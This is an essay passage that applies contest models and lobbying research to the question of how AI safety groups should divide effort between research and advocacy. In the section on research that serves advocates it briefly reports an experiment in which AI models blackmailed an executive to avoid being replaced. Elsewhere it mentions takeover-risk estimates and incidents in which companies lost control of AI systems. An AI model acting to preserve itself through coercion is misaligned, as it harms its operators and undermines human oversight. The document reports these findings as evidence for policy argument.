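With *r* = 1 this is the lottery again. With *r* close to zero, the result is nearly a coin toss whatever anyone spends. As *r* grows, the contest approaches an auction, in which the higher spender always wins. The effect on a side with much less money is large:

| Safety side is outspent | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 | 31% | 17% | 4% |
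| 20 to 1 | 18% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 100 to 1 | 9% | 1% | 0.01% |

The value of modest advocacy depends almost entirely on *r*. If *r* is 0.5, a campaign outspent 100 to one still wins one time in eleven, and the first few units of effort do the most good. If *r* is 2, such a small campaign is close to useless, but a big increase can be worth a lot, so a side should either compete seriously or stay out. For example, going from being outspent five to one to being outspent two to one raises the chance of winning from 4% to 20% at *r* = 2, but only from 31% to 41% at *r* = 0.5.

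An hour of amateur advocacy also achieves less than an hour of professional advocacy. Suppose the safety side is outspent five to one and its staff are half as effective per dollar, which puts it effectively ten to one behind. Its chance of winning falls from 31% to 24% at *r* = 0.5, from 17% to 9% at *r* = 1, and from 4% to 1% at *r* = 2. Lack of skill therefore reduces its chance modestly at *r* = 0.5 but by about three quarters at *r* = 2.

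The exchange between Ngo and Dai can be read as a disagreement about *r*, though neither of them put it in these terms. Ngo argued that the very best performers often account for much of the impact, which amounts to saying that *r* is high in power struggles. Dai suggested that effective altruists should put more into lobbying and public relations even though they are bad at both, which is safer if *r* is around 1 or lower. The evidence on real lobbying does not establish a single value for *r*.

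A side can also improve its chance by becoming more skilled. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2026) uses a version of Tullock's contest in which each side has its own cost per unit of effort, and halving that cost has the same effect on a side's chance as doubling its stake. With the earlier stakes of 100 and 300 and *r* = 1, if training and better hiring let the safety side get twice as much from each dollar, it spends 24, industry responds with 72, and the safety side wins 40% of the time instead of 25%. Its expected gain rises from 6.25 to 16, before subtracting the cost of the training. If its staff were instead half as effective as at the start, it would do best to spend about 12 and would win 14% of the time, for a gain of about 2. So in the lottery version, a weak advocate should spend less but still spend something.

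Advocates can also misjudge how effective they are. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2025) models players who overestimate how much their effort affects the result. More overconfidence always brings more players into the contest. It makes them spend more if it is mild relative to the number of players, but less if it is severe, presumably because they then think a little effort is enough. A new campaign group could therefore spend too much or too little.

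At high values of *r*, no pair of budgets is stable. With stakes of 100 and 300, this happens above about *r* = 1.25. The safety side would then expect to lose money by fighting, so it would rather drop out. But if it did, industry would cut its spending to almost nothing, and the safety side would want to come back. Each side therefore has to make its spending unpredictable, and no formula can give it a single correct budget.

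### Several fronts at once

Campaigns usually involve many legislators, committees or states, and a side has to divide its effort among them. The French mathematician Émile Borel described the basic problem, now called the Colonel Blotto game, in 1921. Two commanders each divide a fixed force over several battlefields without seeing the other's plan, and whoever sends more to a battlefield wins it. Brian Roberson first solved the game for unequal forces and any number of battlefields in 2006. *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2010) summarises the result.

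Suppose ten legislators are undecided. Industry has 100 units of effort, the safety side has 50, and each legislator sides with whoever spends more on them. If the safety side spends 5 on each and industry finds out, industry can spend 6 on each and win all ten. The safety side does better by ignoring about half of the legislators, chosen at random, and spending an average of 10 on each of the others. Industry has to cover everyone, so it also spends an average of 10 on each, varying the amounts unpredictably. The safety side then wins about half of the legislators it competes for, or an average of 2.5 out of ten. Kovenock and Roberson call the safety side's strategy "guerrilla warfare". It stops working once industry has ten times as much to spend, because industry can then match the safety side's entire budget on every legislator.

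When luck matters more, both sides should cover every front in proportion to its value. Lawrence Friedman worked out this lottery version in 1958 while studying advertising budgets, and Kovenock and Roberson give his solution. With ten equally important legislators, if the safety side spends 5 on each and industry spends 10, the safety side wins each of them a third of the time. An underdog should therefore concentrate on a few targets and hide which ones only if a narrow lead in effort decides the outcome. If a good meeting can sometimes beat ten mediocre ones, it is better to see everybody.

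Often a side needs a majority, and winning two legislators out of five is no better than winning none. This hurts the underdog even in the lottery version. A side outspent five to one has a 17% chance with each legislator but only about a 3.5% chance of winning at least three out of five, slightly worse than its chance in a single contest with *r* = 2. The more votes there are, the more the luck averages out. Fan, Kuang and Lu (2026), in *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players*, work out how much luck a contest needs to guarantee a single predictable pair of plans. When the prize depends only on how many fronts each side wins, *r* can be at most one half for three fronts and one third for five. Above those values, under some combination of prize rule and unequal costs, at least one side cannot predict the other's plan.

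### Passing a law and blocking one

A bill in the US Congress usually has to get through a committee, the House, the Senate and the president. If its supporters have a 70% chance of winning at each of these four stages, the bill becomes law 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 24% of the time. Its opponents are the weaker side at every stage but still stop it about three times out of four, because they need to win only once. Supporters would need about an 84% chance at each stage for the bill to have an even chance of passing.

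This calculation assumes the gates are independent. If the same thing decides all of them, such as whether the public is alarmed about AI that month, a bill that gets through the committee is likely to get through the rest, and its overall chance of becoming law could be nearer 70%.

*Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) models a contest in which both sides know about this asymmetry and choose their effort accordingly. The defender must hold every front, while the attacker needs to take only one. The side trying to pass a law is in the defender's position, even though it is the one that wants change. With enough fronts, the defender's expected gain falls to zero, even if it has an advantage on each of them. Sometimes it makes no effort at all.

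With the lottery formula, the result is simple as long as the bill's supporters care enough. If passing the bill is worth *W* to them, blocking it is worth *w* to their opponents, and there are *n* gates, then:

chance of passing = (*W* / (*W* + *w*))^*n*

This holds if *W* is at least (*n* − 1) × *w*. Suppose industry wants Congress to pre-empt state AI laws, and the bill must get through four gates. Passing it is worth 300 to industry, and blocking it is worth 100 to the safety side. Industry spends about 24 at each gate, or 95 in total, and the safety side spends about 8, or 32 in total. The bill gets through each gate 75% of the time and through all four 32% of the time. So the safety side wins 68% of the time, even though industry outspends it three to one. With the same stakes and only one gate, it would win 25% of the time.

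If the safety side wants a new federal law, it loses this advantage. With four gates and an industry that values blocking the law at 300, the safety side would need to value the law at 900 or more for the formula to apply. If it values the law at 100, its expected gain is zero, and it sometimes does best not to try.

The 2025 tax-bill clause against state AI laws failed in much this way, since objections in the Senate were enough to remove it. But Trump's later executive order on the same subject needed no vote in Congress, so a group trying to block a policy can overestimate its safety if it considers only one route. Blocking also protects only existing rules, and most of what AI safety groups want does not exist yet.

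Repeated attempts favour the side that wants a law, because opponents have to win every time. If supporters bring a bill with a 24% chance every year for five years, it passes at least once about 75% of the time, provided that the attempts are independent. On the same assumption, if ten states each consider such a bill in the same year, the chance that at least one passes it is 94%. When one large state's law would change how companies build AI for everyone, industry has to defeat the bill in every such state. That gives companies a good reason to want a single federal rule, apart from the cost of complying with many different ones.

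### What the models leave out

Each side in Tullock's contest can spend as much as it likes and use any money it saves elsewhere. Many safety groups can do neither. A 501(c)(3) can lobby only a little, even when its best response would be to lobby more, and a foundation may restrict a grant to one campaign. In the Colonel Blotto game, unspent forces are worthless. Roberson and Kvasov (2012), in *The non-constant-sum Colonel Blotto game*, dropped that assumption and found that the solution keeps much the same form if the two budgets are not too unequal. Whether unspent money has value matters more in a contest over a single vote. A group that cannot use its money elsewhere should spend all of it, even if industry spends more in response, because in the lottery version of Tullock's contest the group's chance of winning still goes up.

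The standard model also assumes that both sides know what winning is worth to each of them. *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests* lists this among Tullock's assumptions, along with players choosing at the same time and caring only about their average gain. In AI policy, even groups on the same side disagree enormously about the stakes. Somebody who thinks a law would slightly reduce a 50% risk of catastrophe should value it far more than somebody who puts the risk at 1%. If the safety side's stake were 300 instead of 100, each side would spend 75 and the safety side would win half the time.

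When each side knows only its own stake, the mathematics becomes much harder. *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022) notes that no exact solution is known even when the two sides are alike, and computes approximate ones. In *Tullock Contests with Asymmetric Information*, Einy, Haimanko and colleagues (2013) studied contests where the prize is worth the same to both players but one knows more about its value. Both players make the same effort on average, yet the better-informed one wins less than half the time because it can save its effort for when the prize is valuable. A lobbyist with a low win rate therefore isn't necessarily doing badly.

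The model assumes that the safety side's arguments don't change how much industry wants to win, but persuasion can change this. If a campaign convinces some executives that a law would do them less harm than they feared, industry's stake might fall from 300 to 200. The safety side's chance of winning would then rise from 25% to 33%, and its expected gain from 6.25 to about 11. If the campaign instead convinces companies that this law is only the first of many, their stake might rise to 400, and the safety side's expected gain would fall from 6.25 to 4.

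Advocates can get a similar effect by asking for less. Suppose a narrower bill is worth 60 to the safety side instead of 100, but industry would lose only 100 from it instead of 300. The safety side would win 37.5% of the time and expect to gain about 8.4, more than it could expect from the stronger bill. A compromise that gave up the same 40 units but barely reduced industry's stake would be worse than no compromise.

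Some proposals have no organised opponent, but they can still fail because legislators ignore most of what people ask them for. Tullock's formula doesn't account for this, and implies that a side facing no opposition wins for certain by spending a dollar. Replacing *y* with a fixed amount of inertia corrects the problem. The formula for the best effort stays the same, but inertia doesn't respond to what the safety side does. If inertia is 56.25 and the safety side adds ten units to its 18.75, its chance of winning rises to 34% and stays there. Funding for a government institute that tests AI models may be closer to this case than a limit on training is, because the funding threatens few companies' revenue.

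## How should effort be split between research and advocacy?

Governance researchers outnumber advocates in the United States by more than three to one. Green-Lowe (2025) argues in *An Activist View of AI Governance* that advocates should outnumber researchers. He leaves technical safety research out of the comparison because he thinks good technical methods mostly spread by themselves.

### Green-Lowe's argument

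Green-Lowe starts from AI developers' incentives. A company that releases a risky model keeps most of the profit and prestige, while everybody shares the harm if something goes wrong. He thinks the people involved already understand this problem well enough, and that somebody now has to change the incentives, mainly by getting governments to pass laws.

Green-Lowe's next premise is that good policy ideas don't spread by themselves. Companies that expect to lose from a proposal fight it. Politicians prefer to back bills that look likely to pass, so an advocate has to show them that a bill has allies and votes, as well as a good argument for it. Even a proposal without enemies has to compete for attention. He imagines a congressional staffer who works 3,000 hours a year and covers six areas of policy, with 20 topics in each area and 25 proposals on each topic. That leaves one hour a year per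 proposal, and he thinks interruptions cut it to 20 or 30 minutes. In December 2024 he met with at least five congressional offices that were surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws don't cover AI developers, a gap that advocates can explain without new research.

He then suggests that the value of governance work is roughly *Q* × *P*, where *Q* is the quality of the field's ideas and *P* is the power of its advocacy. If nobody promotes an idea, *P* is close to zero, so the idea's quality makes almost no difference.

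Finally, he treats research as support for advocacy, and argues that support staff are worth more the larger the team they support. In his analogy, it makes sense for one person in a team of 1,000 house builders to survey the land full-time, but in a team of two, both should be putting up walls, even if the houses end up badly aligned. Because the country has fewer than 60 full-time advocates, he thinks the field has far too many researchers.

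Green-Lowe also ranks work by its distance from laws and other government decisions that change developers' incentives. Those decisions are at level 0, advocacy is at level 1, drafting bills and running polls are at level 2, commentary on policy proposals is at level 3, and general theory is at level 4. He would put perhaps 10 to 20% of the field at level 2 and most people into advocacy. He finds that much of the existing research is at level 4. One of his examples is a 73-page paper on whether AI could cause human extinction. The paper, from the US research institute RAND, mostly recommends further research. He grants that such papers may bring the field credibility and contacts, but thinks another advocate would do more good.

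How directly work leads to a result is a weak guide to its value by itself, because one study can help every advocate in the country. Green-Lowe accepts this in a reply to a reader, saying that the first study to identify neglected curable diseases could help a million doctors and nurses, which would give its author enormous leverage. He objects to the 200th study of AI risk because only a few dozen advocates can use it.

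### What *Q* × *P* implies

The formula by itself gives advocacy no more weight than research. Suppose there are 100 people, researchers and advocates cost the same, and *Q* and *P* each rise in proportion to the number of people working on them. An even split gives 50 × 50 = 2,500. The current US ratio of about 78 researchers to 22 advocates gives 78 × 22 = 1,716, and so would 22 researchers and 78 advocates.

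To favour advocates, Green-Lowe needs returns to research to diminish faster than returns to advocacy. Let *R* be the effort spent on research and *A* the effort spent on advocacy, with *Q* = *R*^α and *P* = *A*^β. Lower values of α and β mean that returns diminish faster. The value of the work is then highest when:

share of effort spent on advocacy = β / (α + β)

The best ratio is two advocates per researcher if α is half of β, and three if α is a third of β. The current ratio of 3.6 researchers per advocate would be best only if α were 3.6 times β, so its defenders have to believe that returns to advocacy diminish much faster than returns to research.

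The surveyor example supports Green-Lowe if research is like surveying, because two builders without a surveyor still produce houses, and a sixth surveyor adds almost nothing. But he also mentions fire crews, who may be useless without a dispatcher. Advocates for a licensing law need someone to work out first what the licence would require, so at least some research is more like dispatching than surveying.

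Advocacy has diminishing returns too. If a staffer has half an hour a year for a proposal, five advocates who ask to meet about it are competing for the same half hour. But Segerie argues that policymakers may need to hear the same thing from several independent people before they act on it. He thinks funders wrongly treat this repetition as waste because many of them learned to judge work in research, where novelty is the main value. If he is right, returns to advocacy diminish slowly at first, which would favour hiring more advocates.

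### Adding an opponent

*Q* × *P* has no opponent in it. Suppose a safety group has 100 units of effort for a policy project, and that the quality of its proposal is √*R*, so four times as much research makes the proposal twice as good. An opponent spends *b* units against it. With the lottery version of Tullock's contest, the group's chance of success is *A*/(*A* + *b*), and:

value of the project = √*R* × *A* / (*A* + *b*)

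| Opposition (*b*) | Best share for advocacy | Value at the best share | Value with 22% on advocacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 56% | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 65% | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Against weak opposition, a little advocacy makes success likely, so the group should spend most of its effort on improving the proposal. Against strong opposition, its chance of success is almost proportional to its advocacy, so it should spend more on advocacy. But the best share for advocacy never rises above 67%, because the benefit of passing a proposal also depends on how good the proposal is.

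The last column uses the current US ratio of researchers to advocates. At that ratio, the project loses almost none of its value if opposition is weak, but loses a third if *b* is 100. In that second case, one more unit of advocacy is worth about six times as much as one more unit of research. Much of the disagreement about the ratio is therefore about how strongly industry will oppose the project.

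Opposition also makes the whole project less valuable. Suppose the group could spend its 100 units on uncontested work worth 3 on the same scale. It should choose the policy project if *b* is 10, but the other work if *b* is 100 or more. Strong opposition is therefore a reason to consider abandoning a policy project as well as a reason to put more of it into advocacy, though advocates usually mention only the second.

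Large donors have more reason to stay. With opposition fixed at 1,000, doubling the budget from 100 to 200 raises the project's value about 2.7 times, from 0.36 to 0.96. So a project that is a poor use of a small grant could still be worth funding on a large scale.

These figures assume that the opponent spends the same amount whatever the group does. If industry instead sees the group's advocacy and chooses its best response, the two sides spend √(*WA*) in total, where *W* is what winning is worth to industry. The group's chance of success is then √(*A*/*W*), as long as *A* is less than *W*. Quality and the chance of success now each rise with the square root of the effort put into them, so the best split is even, however much industry has at stake. For example, if *W* is 10,000 and the group spends 50 on advocacy, industry spends about 657. A group that thought industry would spend 657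 regardless would put 65% of its effort into advocacy. This mistake would reduce the project's value by less than 5%, so knowing roughly how strong the opposition is matters more than predicting its exact response.

The model also assumes no earlier research, although governance researchers have been publishing for years. If earlier research is worth 50 units and is still useful, the best share for advocacy against opposition of 100 rises from 56% to 79%. Green-Lowe makes a similar argument when he complains of "orphaned" policy ideas, which researchers published years ago and nobody has yet taken to Congress.

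### Segerie's case for advocacy

In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Segerie argues that the field already knows enough to act. His evidence is that companies and governments don't apply the measures they already have. The non-profit SaferAI rates how well AI companies manage risk, and the best score is 35%, for Anthropic. The US government's AI Action Plan includes screening of synthetic DNA orders, which could stop somebody from buying the parts of a dangerous virus, but screening is still not compulsory. However, SaferAI's ratings don't entirely support him. A company that copied all its rivals' good practices would still score only 59%, so some of the missing measures are ones that no company has yet shown to be workable.

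He also uses estimates by Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, of how much political will could reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Greenblatt put this risk at about 45% if the world carries on roughly as it is now, with perhaps ten people inside each company trying to implement safety measures, and at about 7% with a strong international agreement and a slowdown. After Segerie published the essay, Greenblatt commented that he now expected a significantly smaller reduction. Segerie kept the original figures and added a footnote with Greenblatt's newer estimate, a fall from about 45% to about 19%. This fall is still large, but it is one researcher's judgement, and it doesn't include the chance that more advocates would bring about an agreement.

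Segerie measures political will by sorting policymakers into levels. At level 0, they know that serious people think there is a big problem. At level 1, they are convinced that AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. At level 2, they are pushing for safety, and at level 3 they do so even if it does them some harm or they have no allies. He estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he has met in international forums have not reached level 0. The US Congress is further along. Forty members have publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can), and that number has been doubling about every five and a half months. He counts about three members at level 3.

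Segerie wants to move the 100 to 1,000 most influential people up these levels. For US governance work, he proposes one advocate per researcher, or perhaps three, which he calls a rough estimate and gives no calculation for. Among the 258 people in Green-Lowe's count, a ratio of one to one would mean moving about 73 researchers into advocacy, and three to one would mean moving about 138. In the model, an even split is best if *b* is 50 or if industry gives its best response. Three advocates per researcher gives advocacy a 75% share, which is above the model's maximum, so it makes sense only if much of the research is already done or returns to research diminish faster than a square root.

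### Are policymakers unaware?

Advocates can help by making the argument to policymakers who have never heard it, but better evidence may help more with those who have heard it and weren't persuaded. Segerie estimates that a majority of the most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk, but he bases this on his own meetings, mostly in Europe and at international bodies.

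A survey of national security practitioners in the United States, including former under secretaries and retired generals, gives a different picture (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and William, 2026, *AI and the Future of National Security*). According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61% of them put the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above the limit they would set for continuing to push for US leadership in AI. They answered before the incidents of summer 2026, in which companies lost control of AI systems during cybersecurity tests. But the respondents were unusually interested in the subject. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that 93% of them had already worked on AI policy. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, supported the survey.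 So these practitioners may well be worried while most ministers elsewhere have never discussed the subject.

Dean Ball offers another explanation for officials' silence. After a summit in Delhi, he reported that people in global policy circles had heard of AGI and dismissed it, partly because they regard it as an American imperialist idea. Segerie replies that this calls for advocates who are independent of American companies, not for more papers. He adds that Ball changed some minds in Delhi with a report in hand, which suggests that papers help too.

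Segerie's most disputed evidence is an exact-word search of the 1,534 submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance. His team found "cyber" in 518 of them, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one, and he concluded that almost nobody was raising existential risks. A reader then used an AI model to check every submission for meaning and found that 108, or 7%, raised concerns such as loss of control. Many of these used other words. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for example, had written about systems that their developers could not reliably predict or correct.

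Segerie answered that loss of control is a broader concern than extinction. He used another model to review 64 submissions that his own tool had flagged, and found about nine that discussed extinction, human disempowerment or uncontrollable superintelligence. That is 0.6% of the total, so he kept his claim of under 1% and added the 7% figure for loss of control to the essay. The reader was right that the word search was misleading. A UN official reading all the submissions would have found a loss-of-control argument in about one in 14. Either figure is poor evidence of what ministers believe, because organisations sent in the submissions.

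Another reader doubted that convincing officials would be enough, because elected politicians need votes and donations. Many voters already support AI safety rules. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll of 1,007 likely US voters, respondents chose mandatory safety standards over every alternative offered. Segerie points out that polls have shown majority support for regulation for some time, with little effect on Washington. He would rather find one committed legislator, such as Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety bills.

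### What AI safety leaders want more of

Segerie also cites a February 2026 survey of people invited to the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting run by the Centre for Effective Altruism. The survey, taken before the event, covered risks, timelines and priorities, and the organisers published the answers of the 59 attendees who agreed to share them. The median respondent put the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at 25%, and saw a 50% chance that AI would be able to do more than 90% of today's jobs by 2033.

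Survey respondents chose up to three of 14 kinds of work that they thought most needed significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and US-China relations. Technical safety research came tenth, with 15%.

In a separate question, the leaders rated where the field should spend more or less, on a scale from −2 (less) to 2 (more). They most wanted more work on the danger that people would use AI to seize power, with an average of 0.78. They leaned slightly towards less work on AI systems taking over by themselves, with an average of −0.14, but those who expected AGI by 2032 wanted more work on it.

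The survey supports more advocacy than the field has now, but it doesn't show what the ratio should be. Respondents were choosing what to add, and at least one said they had mainly picked the most neglected areas. The answers also don't cleanly separate advocacy from governance research, because "policy and governance" was a single option. Critics said the organisers had mostly invited people with similar views, and one guessed that the group represented about 30% of thinking in the field. That critic also complained that attendees had received memos promoting some of the priorities they then endorsed. An organiser replied that many had probably answered before reading the memos.

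### Research that serves advocates

Segerie doesn't want research to stop, and he would fund some technical projects. He uses the paper on "agentic misalignment" in his briefings because officials can understand its examples of AI models harming their operators. In its experiments, models in a simulated company sometimes blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced. He had thought the field already had enough demonstrations of risk, but changed his mind when he saw how much better this one was. His change of mind is a good reason for caution about his broader claim that the field knows enough, because researchers can't always tell which findings will be useful to ministers until they have them.

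He also wants research on what persuades people. A report by the group Seismic suggests that people may come to care about AI risk through problems they already worry about, such as unemployment or mental health. A professional policy advocate who replied to Segerie described a randomised trial by Social Change Lab that complicates this. It tested how reading about eleven harms affected about 3,500 people's willingness to act. Job loss was the harm people raised first, but it was among the least effective at getting them to act. Extinction resonated least, yet reading about AI in warfare made people more concerned about extinction than reading about extinction did. Advocates who assume that the most popular worry is the best opening could therefore waste many meetings.

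Some research could weaken the opposition. Segerie suggests a free, shared library of safety techniques that smaller AI companies could install instead of building their own. If the library made a rule cheaper to follow, companies would have less reason to fight it. In the model, cutting opposition from 100 to 50 raises the project's value from 2.4 to 3.5, so it would be worth spending up to about 30 of the group's 100 units to achieve that.

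Some of the other projects on his list would help governments turn general support into requirements, for instance by working out what the EU's AI Office should ask of companies. Others would track how many policymakers have moved up his levels. He would also fund research that could prove him wrong.

Green-Lowe similarly advises people who want to stay in research to move a level closer to the decision, for example by drafting a bill instead of commenting on one. He suggests that a researcher who has worked on a paper for four weeks spend eight hours getting it to somebody with the power to act on it.

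### Do advocates know what to ask for?

Several readers of Segerie's essay doubted that existing safety measures are good enough to justify the shift. One pointed out that AI systems that keep learning after release would probably make many current tests useless. Campaigning for laws that require those tests might then do more harm than good.

Segerie replied that he doesn't claim anyone knows how to make superintelligence safe. He thinks cheap measures would reduce the risks from current and near-term systems, and that people would find out whether these measures are enough by using them. Companies won't volunteer information that might justify restricting them, so he thinks governments have to require outside testing and incident reports. His answer is strong for incident reporting, which produces useful information whatever the technology looks like, but weaker for a law that names a particular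 test, because Congress may take years to replace it.

The other main objection is that early rules may lock in a bad approach, as Ball fears. Ngo adds that raising awareness without concrete proposals can make things worse, since people who learn that AI will be powerful may respond by racing to build it. He gives the founding of OpenAI as an example. Segerie partly agrees, but says that advocates now have many specific requests, including support for existing rules such as the EU AI Act's code of practice.

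Green-Lowe is less worried about quality. He thinks that whether a law passes depends more on the news and the strength of its supporters than on its exact contents. He also thinks almost any AI safety law would be an improvement, because he expects the current course to end in disaster. Like Segerie's reply to Ball, this argument won't persuade anyone who thinks disaster is unlikely.

*Q* × *P* can account for the risk of bad rules if *Q* can be negative, since powerful advocacy for a harmful law makes things worse. Suppose *Q*, the quality of a proposal, is √*R* − 3, so that a proposal with fewer than nine units of research behind it does harm. Against opposition of 100, the best share of effort for advocacy then falls from 56% to 45%. Green-Lowe and Segerie would say that the field did those nine units of research long ago. They are probably right about incident reporting, but this is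 much less clear for a licensing system that no country has tried.

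## What do lobbying and persuasion achieve against opposition?

Green-Lowe and Segerie want more advocates because they expect extra advocacy to change what governments do. Most of the evidence on whether it does comes from subjects other than AI, where the richer side wins about as often as the poorer one and lobbyists who take part in experiments usually fail to change legislators' positions. But lobbying by both sides can look useless even when neither could safely stop, because opposing campaigns tend to cancel each other out.

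### Money and results in Washington

In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), the largest study of American lobbying, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues followed 98 issues for four years each. They chose the issues at random from those that lobbyists were working on between 1999 and 2002. They also read 20,000 lobbying reports and interviewed more than 300 lobbyists, officials and congressional staff, according to Pacific Standard's *K Street and the Status Quo*.

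After four years, policy had not changed on 58 of the 98 issues, had changed modestly on 13, and had changed significantly on 27. The side that spent more on lobbying got its way 52% of the time, and the side that gave more to election campaigns did so 47% of the time. Overall, resources explained less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful campaigns.

These comparisons mix sides that were defending an existing policy with sides that wanted to change one. When Baumgartner and colleagues separated the two and measured each side's resources relative to its rivals', money mattered somewhat more. Their statistical model gives these chances of success after two years:

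| | Poor relative to rivals (20th percentile) | Rich relative to rivals (80th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Side defending existing policy | 76% | 94% |
| Side seeking change | 17% | 32% |

A poor defender does much better than a rich challenger. This fits the earlier point that a bill's opponents need to win at only one stage. AI safety groups mostly want new rules, so they are usually in the bottom row. After four years, money had a weaker effect for defenders and no longer had a detectable effect for challengers.

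The president's position mattered more than money. A side seeking change had a 24% chance of success if the administration was not defending existing policy, and 6% if it was. When the administration wanted change, the chance of success for defenders of existing policy fell from 88% to 29%. In one case, the AIDS activist group ACT UP, which had no lobbyists and said it had no paid staff, joined other groups in asking the US to allow generic copies of patented AIDS drugs for Africa. The drug industry's trade association opposed them. Congress dropped the proposal, but President Clinton agreed with the activists and put it into effect by executive order.

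The study can't show whether money keeps issues off the agenda, because it covers only issues that somebody was already lobbying on. Existing policies may also reflect earlier lobbying, so a bias towards keeping them can favour whoever was powerful before. Yackee (2010), reviewing the book, wanted to know more about what causes policy to change, since much of the variation remains unexplained.

Other researchers have found more influence by measuring it differently. The political scientist Martin Gilens found that the positions of the most powerful interest groups predict which policies the US adopts. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) argues that both findings can be right, because a few established groups can be influential even if the two sides' total spending cancels out. Oeri, Rinscheid and Kachi (2021), in *Lobbying Influence*, surveyed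 312 organisations and other participants in Swiss energy policy. They compared whether participants got what they asked for, how influential they felt, and how influential others thought they were. Money was related to all three measures, but participants with more money scored higher on only some of them.

### Effort that cancels out

In the American study, the two sides usually had similar resources, and only 19 of the 98 issues had a large imbalance. Defenders of existing policy kept it in six of the seven cases where they had a large advantage. Challengers with a large advantage won a change in five of twelve cases, about the same rate as across all the issues.

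The value of lobbying is hard to measure when opponents match each other's spending. Suppose two sides spend 10 units each on one bill and 100 units each on another, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the spending. Each side then has a 50% chance on both bills. A researcher who compares the bills will see ten times as much spending on the second but no difference in the results, and may conclude that lobbying doesn't work. But if one side had spent only 50 units on the second bill while its rival still spent 100, its chance would have fallen to 33%.

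An organisation setting its budget needs to know what happens when it alone spends more on lobbying. A study that compares disputes with high and low total spending measures what happens when both sides spend more. The comparison can even make lobbying look harmful, because groups spend most when they expect a hard fight. To avoid these problems, researchers can try to estimate each side's effect separately, or randomly choose whom a lobbyist contacts.

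### The 2009 climate bill

The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode estimated how each side's lobbying affected the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped US greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade emission permits. The bill passed the House in 2009 but failed in the Senate. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying for or against it, according to *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value* from EPIC, the energy policy institute where Rode works.

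Lobbying disclosures don't show which side a company is on, so Meng and Rode inferred this from share prices. As emLab's *Political lobbying and climate policy* explains, people were betting at the time on whether the US would pass the bill. Investors presumably expected a company to gain from the law if its share price tended to rise when the odds of passage rose, and to lose if its share price tended to fall.

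Meng and Rode found that lobbying by those expected to lose from the bill was more effective than lobbying by those expected to gain. Using a game-theoretic model, they estimated that all the lobbying together cut the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points, from 55% to 42%, according to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*. They put the expected climate damage from this at $60 billion. Supporters' lobbying offset some of the opponents', so the opponents' lobbying alone must have reduced the bill's chance by more than 13 points.

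The estimate covers only one bill and depends on the model. It also leaves out advocacy groups, the participants most like AI safety organisations, because Meng and Rode had data only for publicly traded companies. Those companies accounted for about 86% of the spending, according to McMahon's *The Lobbying Against One Bill Cost All Of Us $60 Billion*. McMahon adds that Meng and Rode couldn't rule out the influence of other events, such as the death of Senator Edward Kennedy, which left the Democrats without the majority they needed to overcome a filibuster.

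Both sides' lobbying had diminishing returns, so a side that has lobbied very little may gain a fair amount from its first efforts. Meng and Rode also suggest that giving free permits to carefully chosen companies could improve a future climate bill's chances, since those companies would have less reason to fight it.

### Why lobby people who already agree?

Lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already support them, even though these legislators don't need persuading. In 2006, Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff proposed that this lobbying works as a "legislative subsidy". Legislators care about many more issues than they and their staff have time for. When a group supplies research, draft text and information about how colleagues will vote, working on its issue takes allies less time, so they do more of it. The help is of little use to opponents, who don't want to do that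 work at all.

If lobbying mainly affects how hard allies work, a study that looks only at how legislators vote can miss most of its effect. Baumgartner and colleagues provide some support for this view, finding that sides with more allies among committee leaders and senior agency officials were more likely to succeed, though the correlation was weak. If the view is right, research and advocacy are also complements, meaning that each is worth more when there is more of the other, because a lobbyist without research has less to give an ally.

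David Austen-Smith and John Wright proposed a different explanation in 1994. They argued that groups prefer to lobby legislators who are undecided or opposed, and lobby friendly ones mainly to stop the other side from winning them over. They tested this on the Senate's fight over Robert Bork's 1987 nomination to the Supreme Court, and found that groups tended to lobby friendly senators when opposing groups had lobbied them too.

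On this account, a successful meeting may produce no visible change in a senator's vote. If industry lobbies a senator friendly to a safety group on Monday and the group wins her back on Tuesday, she votes as she would have if neither had come. The group's meeting still mattered, because without it she might have changed sides. Both explanations can be true, but they lead to different plans. A group that follows Hall and Deardorff will put its effort into a few energetic allies, while one that follows Austen-Smith and Wright also has to watch which legislators its opponents lobby.

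### Experiments with legislators

Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, persuaded three lobbyists to randomise which legislators received information about which bills. In the first experiment, a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues briefed legislators in person in a southern state, meeting 22 of the 24 assigned to him. In the other three experiments, lobbyists for colleges in a northern state sent information about education funding, mostly by email.

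| Experiment | Sign of support | Without the lobbyist's information | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, in person | Cosponsoring a bill | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| 2016, email | Tweeting support | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| 2017, email and post | Tweeting support | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| 2018, email | Tweeting support | 0% | 0% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. After adjusting for the mix of bills, the first experiment is compatible with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about three. So it makes a large benefit unlikely but can't rule out a small one.

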